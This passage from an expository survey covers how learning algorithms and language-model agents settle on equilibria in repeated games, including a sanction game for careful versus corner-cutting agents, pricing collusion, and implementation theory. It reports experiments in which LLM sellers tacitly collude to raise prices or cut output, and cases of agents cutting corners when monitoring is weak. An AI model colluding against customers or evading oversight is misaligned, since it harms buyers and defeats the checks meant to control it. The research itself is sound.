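One way to test this argument is to keep exploration constant, as Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) did in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*. They studied two Q-learners that play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and remember one round. Constant exploration prevents the learners from settling permanently, so they measured how much time the learners spent cooperating instead of whether they converged.

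A learner with this memory has four situations to respond to and 16 possible strategies. Earlier work had shown that only three of these can form an equilibrium when both players use the same one:

- always defect;
- grim trigger, which cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round;
- win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise.

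With constant exploration, grim trigger soon collapses into mutual defection because a single stray defection triggers it. Under win-stay, lose-shift, both players defect once after a stray defection and then return to cooperating. The long-run outcome therefore depends mostly on whether win-stay, lose-shift or constant defection is more stable.

A learner leaves an equilibrium only if it starts to rate the wrong action above the right one in at least one situation. Random fluctuations are most likely to cause this where its estimates for the two actions are closest. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore find the smallest gap in each equilibrium and predict that the learners will spend more time in the one whose smallest gap is larger. The reasoning is the same as when counting the errors needed to leave a state, but it uses the gap between estimates instead of the number of errors.

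The sanction game with s below 1 is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so their method applies. Take s = 0.75. Under win-stay, lose-shift, an agent that cuts corners gains 0.25 immediately, because it earns 4.25 instead of 4. In the next round both agents cut corners and it earns 1.25 instead of 4, a loss of 2.75. Without exploration, cutting corners therefore costs it 2.75δ − 0.25. If both agents always cut corners, one that tries being careful loses 1.25. (Both figures leave out a common factor of 1 − δ.)

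Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium when 2.75δ > 0.25, or δ > 0.09. It has a larger gap than the careless equilibrium only when 2.75δ − 0.25 > 1.25, or δ > 0.55. Between these values of δ, careful behaviour is an equilibrium of the repeated game, but the careless equilibrium is more stable.

Exploration raises the bar. Write T for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection, and set the payoff from cooperating against a defector to zero. If a learner explores with probability ε, the condition becomes

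δ > 2(T + P − R) / {(1 − ε)[2(R − P) − ε(T + R − P)]}.

At s = 0.75, the required δ rises from 0.55 without exploration to 0.69 when the agents explore 10 per cent of the time and 0.91 when they explore 20 per cent. Without a sanction, the condition can't be met. A sanction too small to make careful behaviour an equilibrium of a single round may therefore still keep patient learners careful most of the time, as long as they remember the previous round.

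Meylahn and Schäfer tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten starting points for each and 200 million rounds per run. They scored its predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and a rule that always predicts the same outcome gets at most 0.5. The formula scored about 0.91 to 0.92 at predicting whether learners would use cooperative strategies most of the time. It was better at predicting an escape from mutual defection than full cooperation, scoring about 0.95 on whether both players would defect in most rounds but only 0.6 to 0.7 on whether both would cooperate in most rounds. Near the boundary and beyond it, the learners spent a good deal of time in rounds where only one of them cooperated.

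This is good evidence that a cooperative equilibrium can persist because it is resilient to noise, and that fading exploration is not the only way to reach it. But the formula is a heuristic that compares the sizes of the gaps and ignores differences in how much the estimates fluctuate. The researchers also conjecture, but do not prove, that the share of time spent on each strategy eventually stops depending on the starting point.

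That conjecture matters for the simulations because they show the same long wait. With slower learning and less exploration, runs from different starting points still gave different results after 200 million rounds. The researchers therefore limited the main test to learning and exploration rates of 10 to 20 per cent. Even at 10 per cent exploration, a seller sets one price in ten at random, which is a lot of experimentation. A seller that experiments much less may never leave the equilibrium it reached first.

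The disagreement with Abada and Lambin is smaller than it looks. Early experience matters most when exploration fades, because the algorithms get stuck in whatever pattern they have reached. If exploration continues, they can leave that pattern, and the relative stability of the equilibria matters more. More exploration makes cooperation harder to sustain both in the formula and in Abada and Lambin's account.

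### A rule that favours the lowest earner

A learning rule can also select an equilibrium on quite different grounds. In the model of Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, each player holds a belief about how the others behave and plays a slightly randomised best response to it. From time to time it checks the belief against what it has observed. If the belief fails the test, the player draws a new one at random. If it passes, the player usually keeps it but occasionally explores by drawing a new one anyway, with probability

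ξ^f(V),

where V is the long-run payoff the player expects, f is an increasing function and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the overall amount of exploration. Players that expect to do well therefore explore less.

Wang and Wu prove that as ξ approaches zero, the stochastically stable outcomes are the approximate equilibria that maximize the minimum f(V) across players. If f is the same for everyone, these equilibria maximize the lowest payoff. The player with the lowest payoff is the most likely to explore and disrupt the equilibrium, so an equilibrium lasts longest when even that player has little reason to explore.

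In the sanction game, this rule favours careful behaviour at any sanction above 1, while the threshold is 1.5 in the models of Mailath and colleagues and of Young. For example, suppose that s = 1.1, ξ = 0.1 and f(V) = V, with the payoffs from one round as the values. A careful agent that earns 4 then explores with probability 0.1⁴, or once in 10,000 tests, while a careless agent that earns 0.9 explores with probability 0.1⁰·⁹, or about once in eight tests.

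The two approaches disagree because they describe different ways of leaving an equilibrium. In the older models, many agents must err at the same time, so the outcome depends on how many errors each equilibrium can withstand. In Wang and Wu's model, one exploring player may draw a belief that changes its behaviour so much that everyone else's beliefs fail their tests. They all then start again. The size of the basin matters little in this model, and the outcome depends on how often a player explores. A designer therefore can't tell from the payoffs alone which equilibrium learners will favour.

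But the rule depends only on the players' payoffs, and in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce, customers are not players. Wang and Wu prove that if firms are patient, remember enough past rounds and can observe output accurately, suitable learning settings make every stochastically stable outcome collusive. Here, collusive means that even the least profitable firm earns more than the lowest profit any firm earns in the competitive equilibrium. If the firms have the same costs, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the highest level possible when all firms produce the same amount, which in many markets is the monopoly level.

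In the proof, memory lets firms punish deviations. The firms restrict output until they see a sign that one of them has produced a different amount, then produce the competitive quantities for a fixed number of rounds. This punishment must last long enough to outweigh the gain from a single deviation. No firm gains by producing anything else during the punishment, because competitive output is already an equilibrium. A longer memory also cannot reduce the value that the learning rule maximises, because firms can ignore the oldest round and play as before.

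Setting f differently for each firm can change who benefits. A firm that explores more than others at the same profit is more likely to disrupt an equilibrium, so the rule tends to favour outcomes in which that firm earns more.

The conditions under which Wang and Wu call collusion "inevitable" are demanding. Each firm has to know how profits depend on everyone's output, all firms have to hold their strategies fixed for the same long periods, and the game has to be restarted repeatedly to collect data. The number of possible histories also grows quickly with memory. The theorem covers what happens as exploration vanishes and gives no estimate of how long firms would take to reach collusion.

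### Timing and what rivals can see

In both models, the players move at the same time. Online sellers rarely do, since each may change its price when its stock runs low or when a rival's price changes. Conjeaud and colleagues varied how often two Q-learning algorithms updated together, from always (q = 1) to never (q = 0), when they updated only independently. They measured collusion with an index that is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at monopoly profits, and tested whether trained algorithms punished price cuts in a recognisable way.

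| What the algorithm knows about its rival | Always updating together | Updating independently |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | collusion if exploration is low | close to competitive |
| Average price since its own last update | collusion, with punishment | profits little better than under random pricing; hardly any punishment |
| Current price | collusion, with punishment | collusion still strong, with punishment |

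The algorithms in the first row have no memory of past prices and cannot punish a rival, but they still reach high prices through a kind of accidental coordination. When two of them charge low prices, both earn little, and each lowers its estimate of what low prices earn. If they update together, these estimates can fall below those for high prices at about the same time, so both switch to high prices, do well and stay there for a while. If they update separately, the first to switch is undercut by its rival and soon returns to low prices.

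In one illustrative run with two prices, Conjeaud and colleagues let the algorithms update together 100,000 times and then made their updates independent. The phases of high prices stopped, and both algorithms ended up charging low prices most of the time.

Collusion that relies on punishment is sturdier, but it depends on what each firm can see. A firm that sees its rival's current price can tell at once whether the rival has undercut it. An average since the last update may obscure a brief price cut, and it covers a different period for each firm. The researchers therefore suggest that platforms worried about collusion should give sellers averages of rivals' prices instead of live ones.

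*Is Equilibrium Enough?* also cites evidence from petrol stations. Since 2001, Western Australia has required stations to change prices once a day, all at the same time, and most academic studies link the policy to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany made prices public without requiring stations to change them together, and competition increased. These cases fit the simulations, but the two markets differ in many other ways.

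The simulations with memory used only ten runs for each value of q, and exploration faded in all of them. Meylahn and Schäfer kept exploration constant but had their learners move together, so neither study shows whether cooperation would survive both continued exploration and independent timing. But the results suggest that timing matters least when each learner can see what the other is doing now.

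### When one seller learns differently

So far every seller has used the same kind of algorithm. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies what happens to a high-price equilibrium if one seller switches to a no-regret strategy, which represents a person setting prices by hand. In its market, N sellers choose prices between 0 and 1, production costs nothing, and whoever charges least makes the sale.

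The simplest way to sustain a price of 1 is for every seller to threaten to charge 0 forever if anyone undercuts. A seller that cares about the long run will not undercut. But a no-regret learner ignores how its own price affects its rivals' prices, so it soon learns to undercut, and the price collapses.

Sellers can use milder threats, but one switch still brings the price down. All the sellers together earn at most 1 per round, so the lowest earner gets at most 1/N. In equilibrium it cannot gain by switching strategy, so a no-regret strategy would also earn it at most about c = 1/N. Because it has no regret, no fixed price p would have earned much more than that. But charging p would have won every round in which all the rivals charged more than p, so those rounds can make up at most a share c/p of the total. Adding up over all possible prices gives an average market price of at most

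c + c ln(1/c) = (1 + ln N)/N.

This is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. Collina and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for any seller whose profit is no higher than the median, and they construct equilibria that reach the value above.

If M sellers switch, the average price is at most about M/eᴹ⁻¹, whatever strategies the others use. This bound is about 0.41 for three sellers and 0.09 for five.

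The apparent conflict with Wang and Wu's conclusion arises because every firm in their model remembers past rounds and takes future punishment into account. The no-regret seller does not, so the threats that deter those firms don't affect it.

Collina and colleagues also found two cases in which the price can stay close to 1 after a seller switches. In the first, the seller that switches is the one with the highest profit, and the others may be threatening one another more strongly than they threaten that seller. In the second, the AI agents notice the switch and settle on a new equilibrium that takes it into account. The low price therefore depends on the other agents continuing to carry out threats designed for a different opponent.

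Safe behaviour that relies on future punishment faces the same danger. In the sanction game with s below 1, agents might keep one another careful by threatening to cut corners in later rounds. A no-regret agent would still learn to cut corners, because doing so always has the higher payoff within a single round, and it would trigger the punishment. With s above 1, the same agent learns to be careful as long as its partners stay careful, because care then has the higher payoff in each round.

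## What language-model agents converge to in repeated games

The pricing algorithms and no-regret learners in the previous sections follow explicit update rules, but a language-model agent usually learns by reading a record of earlier rounds in its prompt, while its weights (the numbers set by training) stay the same. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves that, under two conditions, such agents approach a Nash equilibrium of a repeated game without extra training.

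### Kang's theorem

The theorem concerns games that repeat without end and in which every player sees all past actions. The conditions are:

- Bayesian updating: the agent starts with a probability for each strategy its opponents might use, and revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it watches them play.
- Eventual best response: from some round on, the agent's plan for the rest of the game earns within ε of the best possible, judged by its own beliefs, however small ε is.

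Both conditions apply only to situations that arise in play, so an agent need not know how its opponent would have answered a move that nobody made. The agent's initial beliefs must also assign nonzero probability to everything that can happen in play. The theorem does not cover some games, such as Rock-Paper-Scissors.

The argument has two steps. First, an agent that updates correctly and has ruled nothing out will eventually forecast play accurately. Second, a plan that is nearly optimal against an accurate forecast is also nearly optimal against the real opponent. If every player follows such a plan, play is close to an equilibrium.

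"Close" has a precise and rather weak meaning. Let μ and ν be two probability distributions over how the game might continue. Their distance is

d(μ, ν) = Σₜ 2⁻ᵗ maxᴇ |μ(E) − ν(E)|,

where E stands for any event that depends only on the next t rounds. The weights halve with each round, so two patterns of play that agree for ten rounds and then have nothing in common are still within 0.001 of each other. Kang proves that, from some round on, play is always within ε of an approximate equilibrium of the remaining game, one in which nobody could gain more than ε by switching. The theorem does not say how long this takes, and the nearby equilibrium may change from one round to the next.

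Language models choose partly at random, so they don't best-respond exactly. Kang models them as guessing the opponent's strategy at random, in proportion to the probability they give each one, and best-responding to that guess. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the loss compared with an exact best response is at most the probability that two such guesses would differ. An agent that gives one strategy 90 per cent and another 10 per cent loses at most 0.18, and this limit falls to 0.02 if the split is 99 to 1. The strategies the agent considers must include the opponent's true one. This is demanding when the opponent is also learning, because its strategy then includes how it learns.

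### Tests in five games

Kang tested the theory with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model. Two copies played each other for 200 rounds, after which each further round had a 75 per cent chance of taking place. The five games were the Prisoner's Dilemma; a coordination game in which the players prefer different outcomes; a game between shops that can take turns running promotions; a game between a helper and a recipient who may shirk; and a game between a buyer and a seller who may supply poor goods.

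The model chose its moves in one of three ways. It picked an action directly, with its reasoning switched off; it predicted the opponent's next move and responded to that; or it named the opponent's likely strategy from a list, and a program then simulated several replies and picked the best. The table shows the share of rounds 190 to 200 in which play matched an equilibrium, as a range across the five games, with 20 runs of each.

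| | Direct choice | Predict the next move | Infer the strategy and plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium, payoffs known | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 100% | 100% |
| One cooperative equilibrium, payoffs known | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Any equilibrium, payoffs learned from noisy results | 69–100% | 60–100% | 90.5–100% |
| One cooperative equilibrium, payoffs learned from noisy results | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

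The "any equilibrium" score is lenient because, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it counts both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so the players fail only if they choose different actions. The cooperative score is stricter, but the prompt described the target pattern and told the agent to expect its opponent to follow it. The result shows that an agent with a planning program can carry out a cooperative scheme, but not that it would find one. The unaided model almost never followed the scheme, so the model and the program together produced the success.

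### Do models meet the conditions?

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) provides evidence on both conditions from Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In its simplest games, a model chose repeatedly between two actions against an opponent that picked actions with fixed probabilities. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the model's estimate of the opponent's strategy from its internal activations. These estimates were more accurate than the ones the model gave when asked.

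In early rounds, the estimates changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires. By round 10, the correlation between the actual and correct changes had fallen below half its starting value, and Llama was adjusting its estimates too little.

The models also made poor use of their estimates. The best reply to the decoded estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95 per cent of games. Llama achieved only 34 per cent of the possible improvement over random play. Adding the decoded estimates to the prompt changed the models' actions a good deal but did not reliably increase their earnings.

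These results do not refute Kang's theorem, which allows a long period of poor play at the start, and these games were short. The prompts also asked for a single letter with no visible reasoning. But an opponent that never adapts is the easiest kind to learn about, and the models got worse at updating as evidence accumulated.

### The folk theorem

Even agents that meet both conditions may not be safe, because repeated games have many equilibria. According to the folk theorem, players who are patient enough can sustain almost any average payoffs they could produce together in a Nash equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

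Take the sanction game with no sanction, and suppose that agents value a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payoff now. Both are careful once every k rounds and cut corners in between. If either fails to be careful on schedule, both cut corners for ever. An agent that breaks the schedule gains 1 immediately (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every later round when both would have been careful (2 instead of 4). The schedule is therefore an equilibrium if

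1 ≤ 2(δᵏ + δ²ᵏ + δ³ᵏ + …), which simplifies to δᵏ ≥ 1/3.

With δ = 0.9, this holds for every k up to 10. Running checks in every round, in one round out of ten, and never are all equilibria. A proof that agents end up near an equilibrium therefore does not establish how often they will run their checks.

A sanction does not solve this. At s = 1.5, both careful and both careless are equilibria of a single round, so any fixed schedule that alternates between them is an equilibrium of the repeated game, even without threats. At s = 2.5, being careful is strictly dominant in a single round, but patient agents could still alternate between careful rounds (4 each) and careless ones (−0.5 each). An agent that was careful in a careless round would gain 0.5, but it would lose far more if the other responded by being careless from then on. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986 that in two-player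 games such threats can be made credible if the players are patient enough.

Agents are unlikely to invent such a schedule, but a guarantee of equilibrium does not rule it out. Another of Kang's results does rule it out. If every agent only predicts the next move and responds to it, and the predictions become accurate, play ends in an equilibrium of the single-round game. At s = 2.5, the only such equilibrium is for both agents to be careful, so the guarantee is firmer for short-sighted agents than for far-sighted ones. With no sanction, though, both short-sighted agents cut corners.

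### Cournot firms that restrict output

Researchers who report that language models depart from equilibrium usually mean the equilibrium of a single round. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had models choose how much to produce and how much to invest in lower costs. They prompted each model to maximise profit and let it keep notes between rounds, but did not give it the demand formula. In the two-firm equilibrium, each firm produces 150 units and the price is 1.

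GPT-4 reached the equilibrium in all three runs against a rival that always played it, after 30 rounds on average, and in all three 300-round runs against a rival that best-responded to the previous round. When two GPT-4 firms competed in nine runs of 300 rounds, they invested close to the equilibrium amount but produced as little as half the equilibrium quantity, and average prices ranged from 10 to more than 80 per cent above equilibrium. The prompt may have made the equilibrium easier to reach in the first two settings, because it stated that the firm had last produced 150 units at a price of 1.

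Producing less was also unusually profitable in this market. Price was inversely proportional to total output, so the firms' combined revenue was 300 however much they produced, and cutting output only lowered their costs. If both firms halve their output from the one-round equilibrium, each firm's profit rises from 60 to 97.5. Either firm could then earn about 110 in a single round by raising its output to 137 units, so the lower outputs are not a one-round equilibrium. But if a firm expects that doing so would reduce its profit to 60 in every later round, it does better to keep its output low as long as δ is at least about 0.26. Prices far above the one-round equilibrium are therefore compatible with Kang's theorem.

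Deshpande and Jacobson conclude that the models restricted output deliberately, because best-response play would have led back to the equilibrium in about three steps from any observed point. That calculation shows only that the equilibrium was easy to reach. A more direct test of whether the restriction was deliberate is to force one firm to deviate and watch how the other reacts.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested Gemini Pro in a repeated two-firm Cournot game. Each firm produces 5 units in the one-round equilibrium, but joint profit is highest when each produces 3.75. Both firms started at 5. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were producing 3.75, which raised each firm's profit by 12.5 per cent. When the researchers made one firm produce 5.625, the other raised its output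 to 5. When they then cut the first firm's output to 2.5, the other returned to 3.75.

The agents knew how many rounds there would be, and cooperation weakened as the end approached. In round 9 one firm raised its output to 4.5, and in the final round output reached 5.25, the best response to 4.5. When the last round is known, the backward reasoning of the chain-store story rules out cooperation between purely self-interested players, so the agents' earlier cooperation departs from what the theory predicts for such players.

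It is unclear how far these results generalise, because most come from single runs and the agents' behaviour depended heavily on the prompt. When Yao and colleagues told agents to maximise profit in the current round only, play converged to the Nash equilibrium. When told to maximise total profit over all rounds, agents changed their actions very slowly. In a game where two agents bid for shares of a resource, the prompt explained that both gain if their bids fall together, and advised each agent to start low, match low bids and punish high ones. Bids then fell from the equilibrium of 0.5, where each agent earns 0.5, towards 0.1, where each earns 0.9. Groups that could see only the total of all agents' actions behaved erratically and failed to cooperate.

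### How fragile is collusion?

The experiments so far paired copies of one model with the same instructions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) varied the sellers in the simulated pricing market that many Q-learning studies use. Most sellers ran a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and the prompt gave each seller a discount factor of 0.95 (patient) or 0 (short-sighted). A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5 per cent of one another for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. The table shows averages over ten runs.

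| Sellers | Final price | Competitive price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted | 1.47 | 1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 1.47 | 10% |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 1.47 | 7% |
| Two patient, one with a 14-billion-parameter model | 1.78 | 1.47 | 21% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that is still learning* | 1.58 | 1.47 | 8% |
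| Three patient | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| Five patient* | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

\* Prices never settled; the figure is the lowest price in round 1,000.

The last three rows differ from the published percentages because Keppo and colleagues compare every result with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. They therefore report that five sellers charge only 3 per cent too much. But the competitive price falls as sellers enter, and under their demand formula, it is about 1.31 for five. Adding sellers beyond three weakened collusion but did not bring prices down to the competitive level.

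Differences in patience and data had the effects theory predicts. In the sanction game with no sanction, an agent that threatens to cut corners forever after a lapse can keep its partner careful in every round if the partner's δ is at least 1/3. If the agent notices only a share ρ of lapses, the partner's δ must be at least 1/(1 + 2ρ). This threshold is 0.5 when the agent notices half of the lapses and 0.83 when it notices one in ten.

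When the sellers used models of different sizes, the price was barely lower, but they took more than twice as long to settle. The larger model tended to set a high price, and the smaller one learned to follow it.

A smaller check with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition, suggests that diversity among sellers offers limited protection against collusion. Two patient sellers charged 57 per cent above the competitive price. The markup was still 36 per cent when one seller was short-sighted and 42 per cent when one could not see its rival's prices. Instructing two patient sellers to avoid collusion lowered their price to 1.04, just above their cost of 1. The written ban in the Institutional AI experiment had no comparable effect.

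Two short-sighted GPT-5-mini sellers priced almost as low without that instruction, settling at an average of 1.05. That price was stable but not an equilibrium, since either seller could have more than tripled its profit by raising its price to about 1.33.

### Making the equilibrium unique

When a game has too many equilibria, a designer can try to leave only one. *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for teams of language models working on a shared task. Such a team can fail because one agent expects to divide up the work while another expects to debate it. Either convention would be an equilibrium if every agent followed it, but a mixture of the two is incoherent.

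Their remedy adds an entropy term to each agent's objective, which rewards it for keeping its choices varied. If τ is the weight on this term, the agent plays a quantal response, the noisy best response described earlier, with λ = 1/τ. In the sanction game at s = 1.6, two such agents are in a symmetric equilibrium when each is careful with a probability p that satisfies

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(p − 0.4)/τ)).

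At τ = 0.1 this still has a solution above 99 per cent and another near 2 per cent, so the starting point matters. Raising τ to 0.3 leaves only one equilibrium. This removes the bad one, but the designer must accept that agents are careful only 78 per cent of the time and cut corners otherwise.

Entropy makes the outcome predictable, but the surviving equilibrium isn't always the safe one. At s = 1.4 and τ = 0.3, the only equilibrium has agents careful 22 per cent of the time. Whether the surviving equilibrium is safe depends on the payoffs, and the dividing line is s = 1.5, the same as for risk dominance.

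Xie and colleagues let τ differ between agents and situations. They prove that if the entropy term outweighs the influence agents have on one another's incentives, the equilibrium is unique and a suitable learning rule converges to it quickly. They add that this condition can be conservative for large language models, and use it mainly as a guide to design. One version of their method learns which prompts to give fixed models, and another fine-tunes the models. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, the two versions scored on average 4.3 and 8.5 percentage points higher, respectively, than comparable methods. This higher accuracy does not establish that the teams of models had a unique equilibrium, and their members had no conflict of interest.

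### Adaptation, training and habit

People use "convergence" for three different processes in language-model agents, and each needs different evidence.

An agent may adapt within a conversation as the record of play grows. Kang's theorem describes this process. The Cournot experiments provide some evidence of such adaptation, since GPT-4 produced less against a copy of itself than against a fixed rival, and Gemini Pro responded to changes in its opponent's output. The agent loses this adaptation when the conversation ends, unless it keeps notes.

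Training changes a model's weights, so its effects carry over to new conversations. The fine-tuned version of DICE works this way. To show that agents converge through training, researchers would have to compare their play at successive stages of training, not just observe a single trained model over many rounds.

A model may also have a fixed habit that happens to match an equilibrium. Sobotka and colleagues found that their models favoured particular action letters regardless of payoffs. A model that prefers the letter B will seem to play the equilibrium whenever the equilibrium action is labelled B. Kang's scores can't rule out such habits because they cover only rounds 190 to 200. Two models that defected from the start would get full marks in the Prisoner's Dilemma without learning anything. Researchers can expose a habit by relabelling the actions, or by changing the opponent halfway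 through and checking whether the model responds.

The distinction matters most for short tasks. The patient sellers in the pricing experiment took an average of 195 rounds to meet the test for stable prices. Agents that exchange ten messages and then start a new conversation may never change their habits, so a designer should test how they play in the opening rounds.

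## Designing rules whose equilibria are stable

A designer who can't predict which equilibrium agents will choose can try to write rules that have no bad equilibria. Implementation theory is the branch of economics that studies when this is possible. *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002) surveys the standard set-up, in which the agents know the state and the designer does not. The state usually consists of what each agent prefers. A social choice rule lists the outcomes the designer wants in each state. The designer builds a mechanism, a set of rules that turns the agents' messages into an outcome. The mechanism implements the social choice rule if, in every state, its equilibrium outcomes are exactly the ones the rule lists.

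This is much harder than making the right outcome an equilibrium. Suppose the designer asks three or more agents to report the state and ignores a single dissenter. Honest reporting is an equilibrium because no agent can change the outcome alone, but so is every agent telling the same lie. The sanction game at s = 1.5 has the same weakness, since cutting corners and being careful are both equilibria. A sanction above 2 solves the problem by making care strictly dominant, but designers can rarely rely on dominance. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if agents may rank three or more possible outcomes in any order, the only rules that make honest reporting dominant are those that always follow one agent's wishes.

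### Maskin monotonicity

Eric Maskin showed in a 1977 working paper that a designer can implement a rule in Nash equilibrium only if the rule is monotonic. Suppose a monotonic rule picks outcome A in one state. It must also pick A in any other state where A has not fallen relative to any other outcome in any agent's ranking.

*Implementation with Near-Complete Information* (Chung and Ely, 2002) gives an example with two agents and three outcomes, which could be three plans for a software release.

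| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's ranking, best first | C, A, B | C, A, B |
| Agent 2's ranking, best first | A, B, C | A, C, B |
| What the designer wants | A | C |

Between the two states, agent 2 changes only how it ranks B against C, and it likes both less than A. Plan A has not fallen in any agent's ranking, yet the designer wants to switch to C, so the rule is not monotonic.

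No mechanism can implement this rule in Nash equilibrium. If a pair of messages leads to A and is an equilibrium in state 1, neither agent can get a plan it prefers to A by changing its own message. In state 2, each agent prefers the same plans to A as in state 1, so the same messages are still an equilibrium and still lead to A.

Maskin showed that, with at least three agents, monotonicity is also enough if the rule picks any outcome that all agents, or all but one, rank first.

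### Discarding bad equilibria on paper

A designer can get around Maskin's result by assuming more about the agents. For their example, Chung and Ely give a mechanism in which agent 1 picks the row and agent 2 picks the column.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | A | A |
| Bottom | B | C |

In state 1, the only equilibrium is Top–Left, which gives A. In state 2, Top–Left and Bottom–Right are both equilibria, but only Bottom–Right gives C, the outcome the designer wants. In that state, agent 2 never does worse with Right than with Left, and does better if agent 1 picks Bottom, so Left is weakly dominated. If the designer assumes that agents never use weakly dominated actions, it can rule out Top–Left in state 2, and the mechanism works.

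Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava showed in 1991 that this assumption lets a designer implement far more rules than Nash equilibrium does, and John Moore and Rafael Repullo had obtained a similar result for subgame perfection in 1988. But as Maskin and Sjostrom point out, a designer cannot choose a solution concept to suit its purposes. Assuming a refined equilibrium changes only the designer's prediction of how agents will behave. The alternative is to set a stricter target and accept only rules under which the good equilibrium itself survives mistakes and adaptation.

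Cabrales (1996), in *Adaptive Dynamics and the Implementation Problem with Complete Information*, compared mechanisms of both kinds. In his model, agents play repeatedly, and occasionally one of them may switch to any message that does at least as well against the others' current messages.

Cabrales first studied a version of Maskin's mechanism, in which each agent reports a state, an outcome and a whole number. If all agents agree on the state and outcome, they get that outcome. A lone dissenter gets its way only if it raises a specific objection that would benefit it only if the others were lying; otherwise the mechanism punishes it. If several agents disagree, whoever names the highest number gets its favourite outcome. This contest over numbers, which critics had called unnatural, helps in Cabrales's model because disagreement always leaves some agent with a reason to change its report.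 Under fairly strong conditions on preferences, the agents will, with probability 1, reach an outcome the designer wants and stay there.

In 1994, Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima proposed a mechanism that needs no such contest but relies on agents repeatedly discarding weakly dominated strategies. Cabrales's agents can reach its target too, but they may not stay there. At the target, an agent can misreport its own preferences without lowering its payoff. A neighbour then has to change its report about that agent to avoid a fine. Small fines push the remaining reports in the same direction, until the agents unanimously support the outcome for a false state.

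The sanction game at s = 1 is a simple example of this drift. A careful agent loses nothing by cutting corners, but once it does, its partner gains by doing the same, and then neither has a reason to return to being careful.

The designer can remove the ties by letting the agents' reports about themselves decide the outcome with a small probability ε. Honesty is then strictly better, though the outcome sometimes misses the target, and Cabrales found that agents converge and stay. But the incentive to be honest is roughly proportional to ε, so reducing ε to hit the target more often also weakens that incentive. If it becomes so small that agents ignore it, the drift returns.

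### Agents that are slightly unsure

Refinements can also fail when agents are nearly certain of the state. Suppose the true state in Chung and Ely's example is 2, but agent 2 thinks there is a tiny chance of state 1, in which agent 2 prefers B to C. Left is then no longer weakly dominated, because it would be the better choice if agent 1 picked Bottom only in state 1. The refinement therefore no longer rules out the Top–Left equilibrium, which gives the designer A instead of C. Chung and Ely prove that, when agents have strict preferences, every mechanism that relies on this refinement to implement a non-monotonic rule has the same weakness.

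Something similar happens in the sanction game at s = 2, where cutting corners is weakly dominated. If agents believe there is a 1 per cent chance that the monitor is switched off, the expected sanction is 1.98. Two corner-cutters then earn 0.02 each, and either would earn 0 by becoming careful, so the bad equilibrium is strict again.

In both cases, the agents are unsure about their own payoffs. Chung and Ely find that the refinement is much more reliable when agents know their own preferences and are unsure only about those of others. A language model that learns its payoffs from a prompt may not be certain of them.

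Mechanisms that rely on subgame perfection are fragile in a similar way. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, illustrate this with a buyer and a seller who both know whether a good is worth 14 or 10 to the buyer. The designer doesn't know, but wants the buyer to pay the true value. The mechanism works as follows:

- If the buyer announces "high", it pays 14.
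- If it announces "low" and the seller does not object, it pays 10.
- If the seller objects, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and can then buy the good for 6. If it buys, the seller receives both the price and the fine, 15 in total. If it refuses, the seller also pays 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

Suppose the buyer announces "low" when the value is 14. If the seller objects, the buyer will buy, because 14 − 6 = 8 is better than a 50% chance of 14. The seller therefore objects and earns 15 instead of 10. The buyer ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, instead of the 0 it would have got by being honest. If the value really is 10, the buyer would refuse the offer after an objection, because a gain of 4 is worse than a 50% chance of 10. Objecting would then cost the seller money, so it accepts the announcement. Honesty is therefore the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

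Now suppose each side sees only an almost perfect signal of the value, and the buyer's signal is more accurate. If buyers were always honest, a seller that saw "high" and heard "low" would conclude its own signal was wrong and would not object. But then a buyer that saw "high" could announce "low" and save 4. Honesty is therefore no longer an equilibrium, however accurate the signals are.

The rule in this example isn't monotonic, because paying 10 for the good is no less attractive to the buyer when the good is worth more. Aghion and colleagues prove that if a mechanism with finitely many moves implements a non-monotonic rule through subgame perfection, some arbitrarily small errors in the agents' information create a bad equilibrium. For monotonic rules, Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues construct a mechanism that withstands small errors in information, with payments as small as the designer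 likes.

### Demanding strict equilibria

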